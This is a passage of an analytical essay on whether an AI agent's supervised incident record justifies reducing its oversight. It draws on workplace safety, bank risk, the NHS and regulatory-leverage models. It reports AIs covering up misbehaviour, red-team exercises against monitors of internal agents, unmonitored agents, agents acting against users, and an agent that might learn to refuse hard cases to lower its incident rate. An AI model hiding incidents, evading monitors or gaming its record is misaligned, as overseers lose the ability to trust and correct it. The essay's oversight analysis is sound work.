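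*OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), compared the injury rates that a sample of sites had reported with the rates OSHA found when it visited. The two differed at 35% of the sites with data. One site had reported a rate of zero when OSHA found 1.7. Discrepancies can run in either direction, so this doesn't mean that a third of sites hid injuries. But some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's rate requirement to press workers not to report injuries.

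OSHA often couldn't check the reported figures because, in almost 80% of cases, its regional offices hadn't obtained the written approval they needed to see medical records before a visit. They also didn't always act on high injury rates. In 2007, 12% of sites had a three-year injury rate above their industry's average. One of them had also been above average in each of the previous four years and was still a Star site.

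Thirty sites had fatal accidents between January 2003 and August 2008, with 32 deaths in all. OSHA let 17 of those sites stay in the programme until their next scheduled review, including one with three fatal accidents. Another site stayed at Star level after OSHA cited it for seven serious violations related to a death and for discrepancies in its injury logs.

OSHA officials told GAO that the best evidence for the programme was that members' injury rates averaged about 50% below those of their industries. That isn't enough because, by the detection identity, members' reported rates would also be 50% lower if they had the same true injury rate as their industries but recorded half as large a share of their injuries.

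Members may still be safer than average. Deaths are much harder to leave out of a log than sprains, and 32 deaths in under six years seems low for a programme that covered over 885,000 workers by 2008, although some industries are much more dangerous than others. OSHA's clearer failing is that it couldn't tell safe members from those that kept poor records. It also had a reason not to check closely, because it had set its regions targets for signing up new sites, and membership more than doubled in five years.

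Four years later, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) found many of the same problems. According to Safety+Health's *OSHA’s VPP controls are insufficient*, 13% of participants had stayed in the programme despite above-average injury rates or safety citations, and OSHA's policy let sites with high rates remain for up to six years. According to ISHN, a safety magazine, 60% of the reported rates in one set of cases differed from the source documents by more than half. The auditors chose those cases by judgment, not at random, so the 60% figure can't be generalised to the whole programme. OSHA accepted the recommendations but maintained that most sites were exemplary. The programme continues, and participants still assess their own safety management every year, according to OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs*, an evaluation of injury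 rates for 2024.

### Banks that understated their risk

A bank that understates its risk lowers its capital requirement immediately. Under the Basel test, the requirement rises only later, and only if the bank's losses exceed its model's risk estimate on enough days.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested whether banks take advantage of the delay. It used 497 quarterly observations from large American, European and Canadian financial institutions between 2002 and 2013. The average over the whole period was 0.54 exceptions a quarter, which looks good against the 0.63 that an accurate model should produce. But the average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards.

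A crisis could produce that pattern without any dishonesty. The researchers therefore compared each bank with itself at other times, and allowed for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses, fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, an increase of more than twice the average number. Banks seem to have understated their risk most when they could least afford to hold more capital against it.

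Banks could understate their risk without falsifying anything, because a risk model contains many choices, such as how volatile to assume prices will be. When their capital was low, the risk they reported responded less to past market volatility, which is consistent with banks choosing convenient assumptions.

Another explanation is that risk models happened to get worse just after banks lost capital. To test this, Begley and his co-authors compared banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones of the Basel test. A bank that has just crossed into yellow already faces many of the consequences, so it has less to lose from further exceptions. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it, and a model's quality is unlikely to change that sharply at a regulatory boundary. I expect few of the 497 observations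 to lie close to the line, so the size of the jump is less certain than its direction.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found a similar bias in lending. Within loan syndicates, groups of banks that lend jointly, the banks with less capital reported lower risk. Comparisons like this are possible because several banks assess the same loan. Regulators can also compare a bank's risk figures with its later trading losses. When a company counts its own agent's errors, a regulator has nothing to compare that count with unless somebody else counts them too.

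### When the count is right but details are missing

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented what happened.

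The DMV said that Cruise had shown it footage only up to the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, but that poor internet connections may have disrupted some showings. They also found that staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

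Nobody disputed that there had been a crash, so a simple count of incidents would have been correct. The missing detail was that the software then moved the car with a person underneath it. That mattered far more for judging the software than the first impact, which a human driver had caused.

Salako and Muhammad calculated how much such details can matter. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident that a car's safety monitor fails no more than about once in nine billion decisions. The monitor then makes around 900 billion correct decisions before failing once. If the assessor knows which kind of failure it was, and has evidence that neither kind is vanishingly rare, regaining 95% confidence takes about ten trillion more correct decisions. An assessor who knows only that a failure occurred would need about a thousandth as many.

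The difference arises because a good system might almost never fail in one particular way. A single failure of that kind is then strong evidence that the system isn't good, but an assessor who doesn't know which kind of failure occurred can't use that evidence. If the assessor can't rule out that a good system would almost never fail in that way, no number of later successes restores the confidence. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of failures that fits the record and using the least favourable answer.

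Missing details made no difference in their analysis when there were no failures. They also assumed the total count was right, so their method doesn't correct for unrecorded incidents.

### Checks that a good record can't remove

The simplest protection is to keep a minimum level of random checks, however good the agent's record is. Someone other than the agent's supplier should choose the sample after the agent has proposed its refunds.

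The minimum share of refunds checked has to be large enough to be useful. If the shop checked only 1%, it would need 15 months without finding an error to show that the error rate was below 0.2%, compared with about six weeks if it checked 10%.

American nuclear regulation combines self-reporting with a minimum level of inspection. Since 2000, plant operators have sent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) performance indicators every quarter. One is the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, and a plant with more than three moves from green to white, which brings extra inspection. But every plant receives baseline inspections, even if all its indicators are green. Inspectors also check whether the reported indicators are accurate, and the NRC uses both the indicators and the inspection findings to set the plant's level of oversight. OSHA's programme, by contrast,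 exempts the workplaces with the best reported figures from routine inspection.

Baseline inspections don't catch everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The plant's indicators had all been green, and the NRC's inspectors had missed the damage too. The operator later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the lid's condition.

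In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to revise this oversight process to reduce unnecessary burdens, as part of a wider rewrite of its rules due by November 2026. Fewer baseline inspections would save plants money, and some inspections may well be redundant. But each cut would leave the NRC more dependent on figures the plants supply.

### Measuring what reviewers miss

Random checks don't help if the person doing them isn't paying attention. Planting known errors, as Weber and Taneja suggest, addresses this by measuring the share that the checker catches. Airport security similarly inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

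Suppose the shop plants 50 wrong refunds in a month, and the employee catches 20 of them. The catch rate is about 40%, so if the employee also corrected 12 real errors, the agent probably made around 30. With only 50 planted errors, the catch rate could plausibly be from 26% to 55%, which puts the number of real errors between about 22 and 45. Even the lowest figure is above the shop's limit of 20.

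If the planted errors are easier to spot than the agent's real mistakes, the estimated catch rate will be too high. Planting errors also changes the catch rate, because an employee who finds an error every few hours will stay more alert than one who finds an error every few days. The shop benefits from this as long as the planting continues. The shop must also remove the planted refunds before anyone pays them.

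Another way to estimate how many errors a reviewer misses is to have a second reviewer check the same refunds independently. If the first finds 15 errors, the second finds 12, and six appear on both lists, the second found 40% of the first one's errors. This suggests that the second reviewer's 12 errors are about 40% of the total, which is again about 30. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same difficult cases, for example because neither has the information needed to spot them.

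### Outside auditors at AI companies

In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, proposed that assessors review a developer's internal record of AI misbehaviour and then test whether it understates the risk. Without that test, the developer with the worst monitoring could look the safest because it detected the fewest incidents.

One way to run such a test is to attack the monitoring. METR's *Updates* describe two exercises, one at Anthropic in March 2026 and one at OpenAI in October, in which testers spent three weeks trying to get past the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. Like planted errors, these exercises show that some misbehaviour could go unrecorded, although they don't show how often this has happened.

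Some activity may not be monitored at all. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a case that Anthropic disclosed in August, in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored. Almost no incidents in that work would be detected, so counting it as exposure would make the company's incident rate look lower.

Unlike a factory or a bank, an AI system under supervision may itself tamper with the evidence. METR warned in October that AIs were starting to cover up misbehaviour, and urged developers to protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. At a minimum, an agent shouldn't be able to edit the logs people use to calculate its incident rate.

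Auditors also need access, and so far developers have set the terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Calculating a rate from that number would require knowing how much work the agents did, and a company with better monitoring would probably have contributed more incidents.

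The terms of these reviews have improved somewhat. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Two weeks later, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it saw extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the missing material.

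Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can continue by mutual consent. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs, but an auditor who needs the company's consent to continue is in a weaker position than a bank supervisor.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the company's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and clear ways to raise serious concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations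 may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. No other American state had required this before. Yearly audits are infrequent, though, for systems that change every few months.

It is also unclear what an auditor would check. In payments, an auditor can recalculate a fraud rate using a formula in the regulation. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that AI companies don't make standardised claims about safety that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. An earned-autonomy rule that defined what counts as an incident, how to measure exposure and what period to cover would at least give auditors a number to check, though a correct number would still cover only the kinds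 of incident that the rule defines.

Researchers can sometimes count incidents without relying on the developer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents at work, some from a public dataset, so its count can be expressed as a rate. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) judged existing incident monitoring ineffective for finding AI systems that covertly pursue their own goals, so in *Scheming in the wild* they developed a prototype method for finding such cases in publicly available material. Neither approach covers what agents do inside a company that publishes nothing, but a large gap between an outside count and the developer's own would be a good reason for an audit.

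### Making it safer to report than to hide

Employees often know about incidents that no auditor would find. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of AI developers who report serious dangers. Such protection matters because employees may suffer for recording an incident. Workers at exempt sites in OSHA's programme could trigger an inspection by complaining, yet some still described pressure not to report injuries. Whistleblowing also can't reveal incidents that nobody noticed.

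Penalties can also favour honesty. Begley and his co-authors cite work by the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who showed that offenders may choose to report themselves if they face a certain but smaller penalty for doing so and a larger one if an inspector catches them. If an honest report costs a company *F*, and an inspector would discover a hidden incident with probability *q*, the penalty for hiding it must be greater than:

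*F* ÷ *q*

At the refund shop, an error that pushes the agent over its limit triggers two months of full approval, which costs about $12,000. If the agent's supplier pays that cost and audits find a tenth of hidden errors, the penalty for hiding one has to exceed $120,000 to deter hiding. That is a strange punishment for concealing a $40 mistake, and a small supplier might be unable to pay it.

The shop would do better to check more refunds or to lower the cost of an honest report. If audits found half of hidden errors, the penalty would need to be only $24,000. If the shop's first response to an error were instead to check half of the refunds for a week, an honest report would cost about $600, and a penalty of just over $6,000 would be enough even if audits found only a tenth of hidden errors.

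The bank study suggests a limit to this approach. A bank that is short of capital today may risk a larger penalty next year, because by then it may have recovered or nobody may have noticed. A company close to losing a major customer could reason the same way about its agent's errors. Cruise's case suggests that losing permission to operate is a stronger threat than a fine. Cruise had spent billions of dollars, so the $500,000 it paid to settle the criminal case over its false report was a small sum. The suspension, however, took its driverless cars off California's roads within a day.

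A heavy penalty for concealment can also discourage a company from looking for errors, since it can't conceal errors it never found. The Basel rules partly address this by counting a day without figures as an exception. The shop could likewise count every refund with a missing log as an error. It could also suspend reduced oversight in any month when the employee caught too few of the planted errors.

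## Incentives to meet the threshold without becoming safer

Even when everyone counts incidents honestly, a company may find cheaper ways to keep its incident rate low than making its system safer. The fifth premise is that the prospect of lighter oversight encourages companies to make their systems safer rather than just make them look safer. A good theoretical argument for this premise began as an attempt to explain why factories obey pollution rules.

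### Why firms pay to keep a good record

In the simplest economic model, a firm obeys a rule if compliance costs no more than the expected penalty, which is the chance of an inspection multiplied by the fine. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) explains that regulators often can't just raise the fine, because laws cap it, a huge but rare fine looks capricious, and no firm can pay more than it owns. Yet many firms comply even where inspections are infrequent and fines are low.

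In a model the economist Winston Harrington proposed in 1988, the regulator divides firms into a favoured group, which it rarely inspects, and a targeted group, which it inspects often. A firm caught breaking the rules moves into the targeted group, and a firm found complying there may move back. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the model in a laboratory.

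| | Favoured group | Targeted group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection per period | *p*₁ = 20% | *p*₂ = 50% |
| Fine for a violation | *F*₁ = 50 | *F*₂ = 300 |
| Expected fine for violating | 10 | 150 |
| Way out | An inspector finds a violation | An inspector finds compliance, and the regulator then releases the firm with probability *u* = 90% |

Suppose compliance costs *c* = 200 per period, and the firm values next period's money at *β* = 0.9 of this period's. In the simple model, the firm will never comply, because 200 is more than either expected fine.

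The two-group model gives a different answer because membership of the favoured group is valuable. A firm that always violates saves 140 per period by being in the favoured group, and goes on saving until an inspector catches it. Its total saving *D* is therefore:

*D* = (*p*₂*F*₂ − *p*₁*F*₁) ÷ [1 − *β*(1 − *p*₁)] = 140 ÷ 0.28 = 500

By complying in the targeted group, the firm avoids the expected fine of 150 and also gets a 45% chance (*p*₂*u*) of returning to the favoured group next period. Compliance is worthwhile if:

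*c* ≤ *p*₂*F*₂ + *βp*₂*uD* = 150 + 202.5 = 352.5

So the firm will pay 200 to avoid an expected fine of 150, an effect economists call leverage. The effect depends heavily on the chance of release. If *u* is 10% instead of 90%, the limit falls to 172.5 and the firm stops complying.

### Firms that comply only until they are trusted

In the favoured group, the same firm complies only if the cost is at most *p*₁*F*₁, or 10. The threat of demotion adds no incentive, because demotion would at worst make the firm comply from then on, at the same 200 per period it would pay by complying now. The firm therefore breaks the rules whenever it is in the favoured group, which is 69% of the time with these numbers, and complies otherwise.

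The scheme still produces some compliance. The regulator inspects the firm in about 29% of periods. If it spread those inspections evenly and always charged the higher fine, the expected fine would be 88 and the firm would never comply.

For earned autonomy, the model's prediction is discouraging, but one of its assumptions doesn't fit. Inspections cost Harrington's firms nothing, whereas heavy oversight of an AI agent is expensive in itself. If a firm in the targeted group also has to pay *k* per period for oversight, it will comply in the favoured group when:

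*c* ≤ *p*₁*F*₁ + *βp*₁*k* ÷ (1 − *β* + *βp*₂*u*)

At a compliance cost of 200, *k* must be at least 533. Losing reduced oversight can therefore be enough to keep a trusted company careful, if the company pays for the extra oversight. At the refund shop, full approval costs $6,000 a month more than checking a tenth. If the shop pays this and an outside supplier maintains the agent, the supplier has much less reason to take care.

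### Tests of the model

Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students each choose 61 times whether to comply or violate, for small cash payments. The table shows how often they violated when the chance of release was 90%.

| Cost of complying | Favoured group: predicted | Favoured group: observed | Targeted group: predicted | Targeted group: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 15% |
| 100 | 100% | 83% | 0% | 18% |
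| 200 | 100% | 89% | 0% | 37% |
| 375 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 64% |

The students responded to the incentives, but less sharply than the model predicts. At a cost of 200, cutting the chance of release to 10% should have raised violations in the targeted group from 0% to 100%, but they rose only from 37% to 49%. Cason and Gangadharan explain this by assuming that people choose the more profitable option more often, but not every time. At this cost, which best illustrates leverage, the predicted violations in the favoured group occurred more reliably than the predicted compliance in the targeted group.

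Evidence from real firms is more encouraging. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of American pulp and paper mills, in which regulators inspected violators more often for one or two quarters. They also cite a study of Canadian petroleum storage, in which inspections slightly deterred later violations. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) modelled American air pollution rules, which impose high fines and a special designation on repeat offenders. They estimated that ending this harsher treatment while keeping total fines the same would raise pollution damage by 164%. Plants in their model comply by investing in equipment, which presumably keeps working after scrutiny eases. A lasting fix to an AI agent would likewise keep working after oversight was reduced, unlike care that someone has to renew every month.

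*Regulatory Dealing* offers a rival explanation for the original puzzle, arguing that regulators may tolerate violations in some areas in exchange for compliance in others. If so, bargaining may explain some of the compliance that people attribute to leverage.

Other theorists have proposed different rules for moving firms between groups. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) found that a regulator could save inspections by moving firms into the targeted group at random and releasing them only after an inspection showed compliance. This makes sense if most favoured firms are violating, since the regulator learns little by inspecting them. A 1984 model, four years older than Harrington's, includes a third group that firms can never leave. This deters violations strongly, but if inspectors sometimes accuse compliant firms by mistake, every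 firm eventually ends up in that group. Permanently revoking an AI agent's autonomy would have the same problem.

### Six ways to improve the refund agent's record

Suppose the refund agent makes 30 errors in 10,000 refunds, 10 of them in 9,000 ordinary returns and 20 in 1,000 disputes. Its error rate is 0.3%, above the shop's 0.2% threshold. Each change below makes the record look better, or exploits a good one, without anyone miscounting.

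| Distortion | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding easy cases | The agent also handles 15,000 refunds for orders cancelled before dispatch, which it never gets wrong | 30 errors in 25,000, or 0.12% |
| Refusing hard cases | The agent passes every dispute to an employee | 10 errors in 9,000, or 0.11% |
| Splitting tasks | The agent refunds each item separately, with three items per order and each error affecting one | 30 errors in 30,000, or 0.10% |
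| Timing risky work | The shop holds back disputes until two qualifying months are over | 0.11% for two months, then 3,000 disputes with only a tenth checked |
| Stopping just under the threshold | The supplier improves the agent until it passes, then stops | 12 errors a month when 3 were achievable |
| Lapsing after promotion | The supplier switches to a cheaper, less accurate model once the shop checks only a tenth | 30 errors a month, with about 3 in the sample |

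The first three would pass even if the threshold were applied to the upper confidence bound. Adding easy cases resembles a tactic Heyes describes in pollution control, where firms build "sanitized areas", clean and useless parts of a plant that make an inspector less likely to sample the dirty ones. Similarly, payments law uses a pooled fraud rate, in which safe payments can offset risky ones.

Refusing hard cases isn't always a distortion. The owner may want a person to settle disputes, and an agent that recognises its limits is safer than one that doesn't. Refusal becomes a distortion if the shop uses the better record to relax oversight of disputes, or if customers with difficult cases wait weeks for an answer.

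In the refund shop example, the last row corresponds to Harrington's favoured group. If the shop restores full approval only after five errors in a month's sample, it would detect the worse model in fewer than one month in five.

### "Earned autonomy" in the English health service

From 2001 the government gave each trust in England's National Health Service (NHS) an annual star rating. A trust is an organisation that runs hospitals or other services. The ratings were based on about 50 kinds of targets, of which a few key ones mattered most. Managers of poorly rated trusts risked public shaming and dismissal, while strong performers could receive "earned autonomy" from detailed inspection and oversight. Bevan and Hood (2006) examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters*.

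Reported performance improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments. By spring 2004 only 5.3% did, even though more people were using them. Since 1996, ambulance services had been expected to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some managed only 40% in 1999–2000. After the target began to count towards star ratings, even the worst services reached nearly 70%. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was waiting more than a year for planned hospital admission. In the rest of the UK, which had no star ratings, the share of people on the waiting list who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

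The comparison between England and Wales is fairly strong evidence that the incentives changed behaviour. Funding and goals remained broadly similar in the two countries, according to LSE, where Bevan worked. But the incentives also led to gaming. The distribution of ambulance response times should have tailed off smoothly, yet some services' records had a spike at eight minutes and few times just above it. Inspectors found that a third of services had "corrected" their times to get under the limit.

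Those corrections were false reports, but other responses left the figures true:

- Some ambulance services allegedly moved their bases from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes.
- Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours.
- Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while their performance was being measured.
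- One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

There is also anecdotal evidence that surgeons became reluctant to operate on high-risk patients after the publication of death rates.

Nobody audited the figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood couldn't say how much of the improvement was real. Patient surveys suggest that some of it was. In 2004–05, 77% of surveyed patients reported spending less than four hours in the emergency department, up from 69% two years earlier, though the official figure was 96%. Bevan later defended the policy in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009), arguing that targets had brought real improvements in care.

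The star ratings ended in 2005, but the government is now reviving earned autonomy. In November 2025 it named eight trusts for early assessment as "advanced foundation trusts" (NHS England, *Advanced foundation trusts*), and in June 2026 it announced the first six (Waters, 2026, *Advanced foundation trusts*). NHS England's *Advanced Foundation Trust Programme policy framework* says the aim is to "re-establish the principle of earned autonomy", and credits that principle with substantial improvements in the 2000s.

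The new scheme is better protected against gaming on entry. NHS England's *Advanced Foundation Trust Programme*, the guide for applicants, requires good results for two consecutive quarters, a satisfactory inspection rating, no service rated inadequate, and a good score for leadership. Assessors also interview staff and may observe board meetings. The policy framework cites Mid Staffordshire, a foundation trust where care failed appallingly, as a warning against losing sight of a hospital's purpose.

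After promotion, the scheme looks more like Harrington's favoured group. Trusts generally get more time to fix problems before NHS England responds, and they keep their freedoms unless their capability falls significantly. League tables and annual reviews continue, and serious failures bring quicker intervention. The government also wants every trust to qualify by 2035, which will pressure assessors to pass trusts that fall short.

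### Developers, deployers and the AI system itself

A hospital trust both provides care and manages its own record. With an AI agent, different parties may do the work and manage the record, and each can respond to the incentive in its own ways.

The developer can lower the incident rate by improving the agent, or by tuning it to refuse difficult cases and split its work into smaller tasks. The developer benefits if a good record helps sell the product. The organisation that deploys the agent decides which cases to send it and when, so it is better placed to add easy cases or delay risky ones. It also benefits from lighter oversight if it pays the reviewers. An outside regulator would therefore have to watch both the developer and the deploying organisation. The refund shop's owner has less reason to manipulate the record, because the shop bears much of the cost of wrong refunds.

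An AI system responds to the prospect of reduced oversight only if its training makes it do so. A refund agent that nobody retrains won't become more careful in order to earn more freedom. But if the developer rewards a low incident rate in training, the agent may learn to refuse disputes, even though nobody intended it, because refusing them raises the reward just as handling them accurately does.

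*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies when an AI system's gain from acting alone also benefits the person overseeing it. In the model, an existing agent proposes an action, and an added AI layer chooses to "play" (go ahead) or "ask". At the same time, a human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can correct the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the human oversees.

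The guarantee applies when the two sides' long-run values have this form:

value to the AI = *Φ* + *U*(AI)

value to the human = *Φ* + *U*(human)

Here *Φ* is a shared term, and the AI's choices can't affect *U*(AI). If the AI gains by switching from asking to playing in one situation, the gain must come from *Φ*, so the human gains the same amount through *Φ*. The human can't be worse off overall if *U*(human) doesn't fall when the AI asks less often, a condition Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption.

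The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the AI and the human the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. The guarantee is then true almost by definition, but it weakens quickly if the rewards differ. If each side has a private reward of up to *κ* per step, the human could lose as much as 4*κ* ÷ (1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor. At *γ* = 0.99, a private reward of 0.1 per step allows a loss of up to 40. For comparison, the penalty for an unsafe action was 50 in one of the paper's experiments.

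That experiment used a simulated grid in which lava appeared after the agent had learned its route. During training, the share of unsafe actions fell from about 15% to zero, and interventions fell from about half of steps to 28%. A second experiment used 144 office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, with 30 reserved for testing. After training, the AI asked the human in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. A language model played the human, so the experiment doesn't show how a tired employee would respond.

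In both experiments, the researchers defined which actions were dangerous and penalised them directly in training. The results support the fifth premise when the measure captures the harm, but the experiments didn't test what happens when an AI system can improve its score without reducing the harm. The AI in these experiments also decided when to ask, whereas under earned autonomy people decide how much to check. Whether a system behaves well only while people are watching is a separate question.

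### Making the threshold harder to game

A fixed case mix is the best defence against adding easy cases. If the shop always gives ordinary returns 90% of the weight and disputes 10%, the agent's rate stays at 0.30%, however many cancelled orders it handles. If the agent refuses every dispute, the shop has no data for that 10% and can decline to relax oversight. The shop also has to count a customer's whole order as one case, or splitting orders into several cases will still lower the rate. The supplier could still favour easy cases within each category, so the shop needs to review the definitions occasionally.

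Using several measures helps if gaming one makes another worse. For example, the shop could track both the share of requests that the agent passes to employees and how long customers wait. But the NHS had dozens of targets and still neglected follow-up eye appointments. Bevan and Hood cite a classic economic model in which neither a few good measures nor many poor ones can prevent serious distortion. Each extra test also fails some good agents by chance. If a good agent has a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 77% chance of passing them all.

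Bevan and Hood recommend publishing how assessment works but keeping some details secret until afterwards, as with speed cameras that may or may not be switched on. The shop could announce that it will judge the agent on two months drawn at random from the past year. Nobody would know in advance which months count, so nobody could hold back disputes just for those months. This wouldn't prevent distortions that last all year, such as task splitting. It would also make it harder for the supplier to predict whether its agent will pass.

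Changing what the measure counts can help too. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that the service later replaced its eight-minute target with a seven-minute target for the right vehicle to arrive. This would give it less reason to send whichever vehicle can get there first. The article also notes that patients with less urgent needs, whose calls had no target, sometimes waited several hours.

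Graded rewards give the supplier a reason to keep improving after the agent passes. Under the shop's current rule, the 21st error in a month triggers two months of full approval, which costs about $12,000, while reducing errors from 19 to 6 earns nothing. The shop could instead check 10% of refunds when the agent makes five errors or fewer per 10,000, and another 6% for each further error, up to 100% at 20. Each error avoided between those limits would save $400 a month in checking. If the supplier paid for the checks, it would have a steady reason to fix faults and much less reason to manipulate the record to hide one more error.

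A graded scale needs more data than a single cut-off. When the shop checks only a tenth of refunds, each error in the sample represents about ten overall, so a single chance error could raise checking from 10% to 40%. Averaging over six months would reduce these swings but also slow the response to a sudden failure, so the shop would need a separate rule for restoring full approval at once.

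## Whether a supervised record predicts unsupervised behaviour

Even an honest count of the right incidents describes an agent working under supervision. The sixth premise is that this record predicts how the agent will behave with less supervision. The premise can fail if the reviewer's involvement improved the record, if the conditions or the system change, or if the system behaves well only while people are watching.

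### The reviewer's share of the record

Suppose an agent errs in 2% of cases and a reviewer catches 90% of its errors. Errors then get through in only 0.2% of cases, but as in the refund example at the start, that figure is misleading because harm would be ten times as common without the reviewer. Removing a reviewer who catches a fraction *d* of errors multiplies the harm by 1 ÷ (1 − *d*), so the better the reviewer, the more the record understates unsupervised harm.

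| Catch rate | Harm with the reviewer | Harm without | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 2% | 2 times |
| 90% | 0.2% | 2% | 10 times |
| 99% | 0.02% | 2% | 100 times |

The remedy is to count errors before the reviewer corrects them, as the refund shop does by counting proposals. The reviewer misses one error in ten, so they will record an error rate of 1.8% instead of 2%, but the shop can adjust for this by planting known errors to measure the catch rate.

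Counting the errors in an agent's proposals under full approval works well if each case is separate from the next. If it isn't, correcting one error may prevent another. Suppose the agent treats its recent decisions as precedents, so that it errs 2% of the time after a sound decision but half the time after an uncorrected error. With the reviewer in place, its error rate before correction is about 2.1%. Without the reviewer, the rate settles at 3.8%, and harm rises about eighteenfold instead of the tenfold that the count would have led us to expect.

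The shop could find out by letting every refund go out immediately and reading them all the next morning, as Utah planned for the second phase of its prescription pilot. The agent would then work without help while people still saw all its errors. A month of this would be better evidence for checking only a tenth of refunds than another month of approving each one before it goes out.

### When the conditions change

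The agent's work may also change when oversight falls. Customers who want to cheat the shop have little to gain while an employee reads every request, but more of them may try once they learn that the agent issues most refunds without review. The shop may also have collected its record in spring and relaxed oversight just before Christmas, when the requests may be different.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (August 2026) describes a way to give an old record partial credit after such a change, whereas assessors often either accept the record in full or discard it. The method uses conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with what the assessor is willing to state.

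Its example is a self-driving car that has operated in a city through the winter and will now operate there in summer. The unit of exposure is a scenario, a short sequence of events on the road. The assessor wants to show that the car will fail in at most one summer scenario in 1,000, and starts with these beliefs:

- For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000.
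- The assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. The reason is that difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving, compared with 14% of winter driving.

The paper calculates 84.4% confidence that the car meets the target after 200 summer scenarios without a failure and no winter driving. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises this to about 89.9%. About 120 more summer scenarios, roughly an eighth as many, would have the same effect. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how far confidence can rise.

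Even these figures look too high. The formula for conservative inference given earlier gives about 83% with no winter driving. With the winter driving, one set of beliefs that meets all the stated conditions gives only about 85%. Those beliefs include a 10% chance that the car never fails in winter but fails slightly too often in summer. The paper omits its proof, so its calculation may rest on a further assumption. Either way, the example shows that a record from other conditions is worth much less than one from the new conditions.

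The method also assumes that the car stays the same and has not failed in either season. Its most important assumption is that the new conditions are probably no worse, which weather and traffic statistics can support for a car. When a company reduces oversight, the equivalent assumption is that the agent will do no worse with fewer checks, which is the sixth premise itself. The shop can justify part of this assumption by choosing at random which refunds to check, so that the checked and unchecked refunds are of the same kinds. Random selection can't show how customers will react to lighter checking or whether the agent will behave differently.

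### When the system changes

If a supplier replaces the model behind a shop's refund agent and the shop leaves the agent's permissions in place, the new model has permissions that were granted based on the old model's record.

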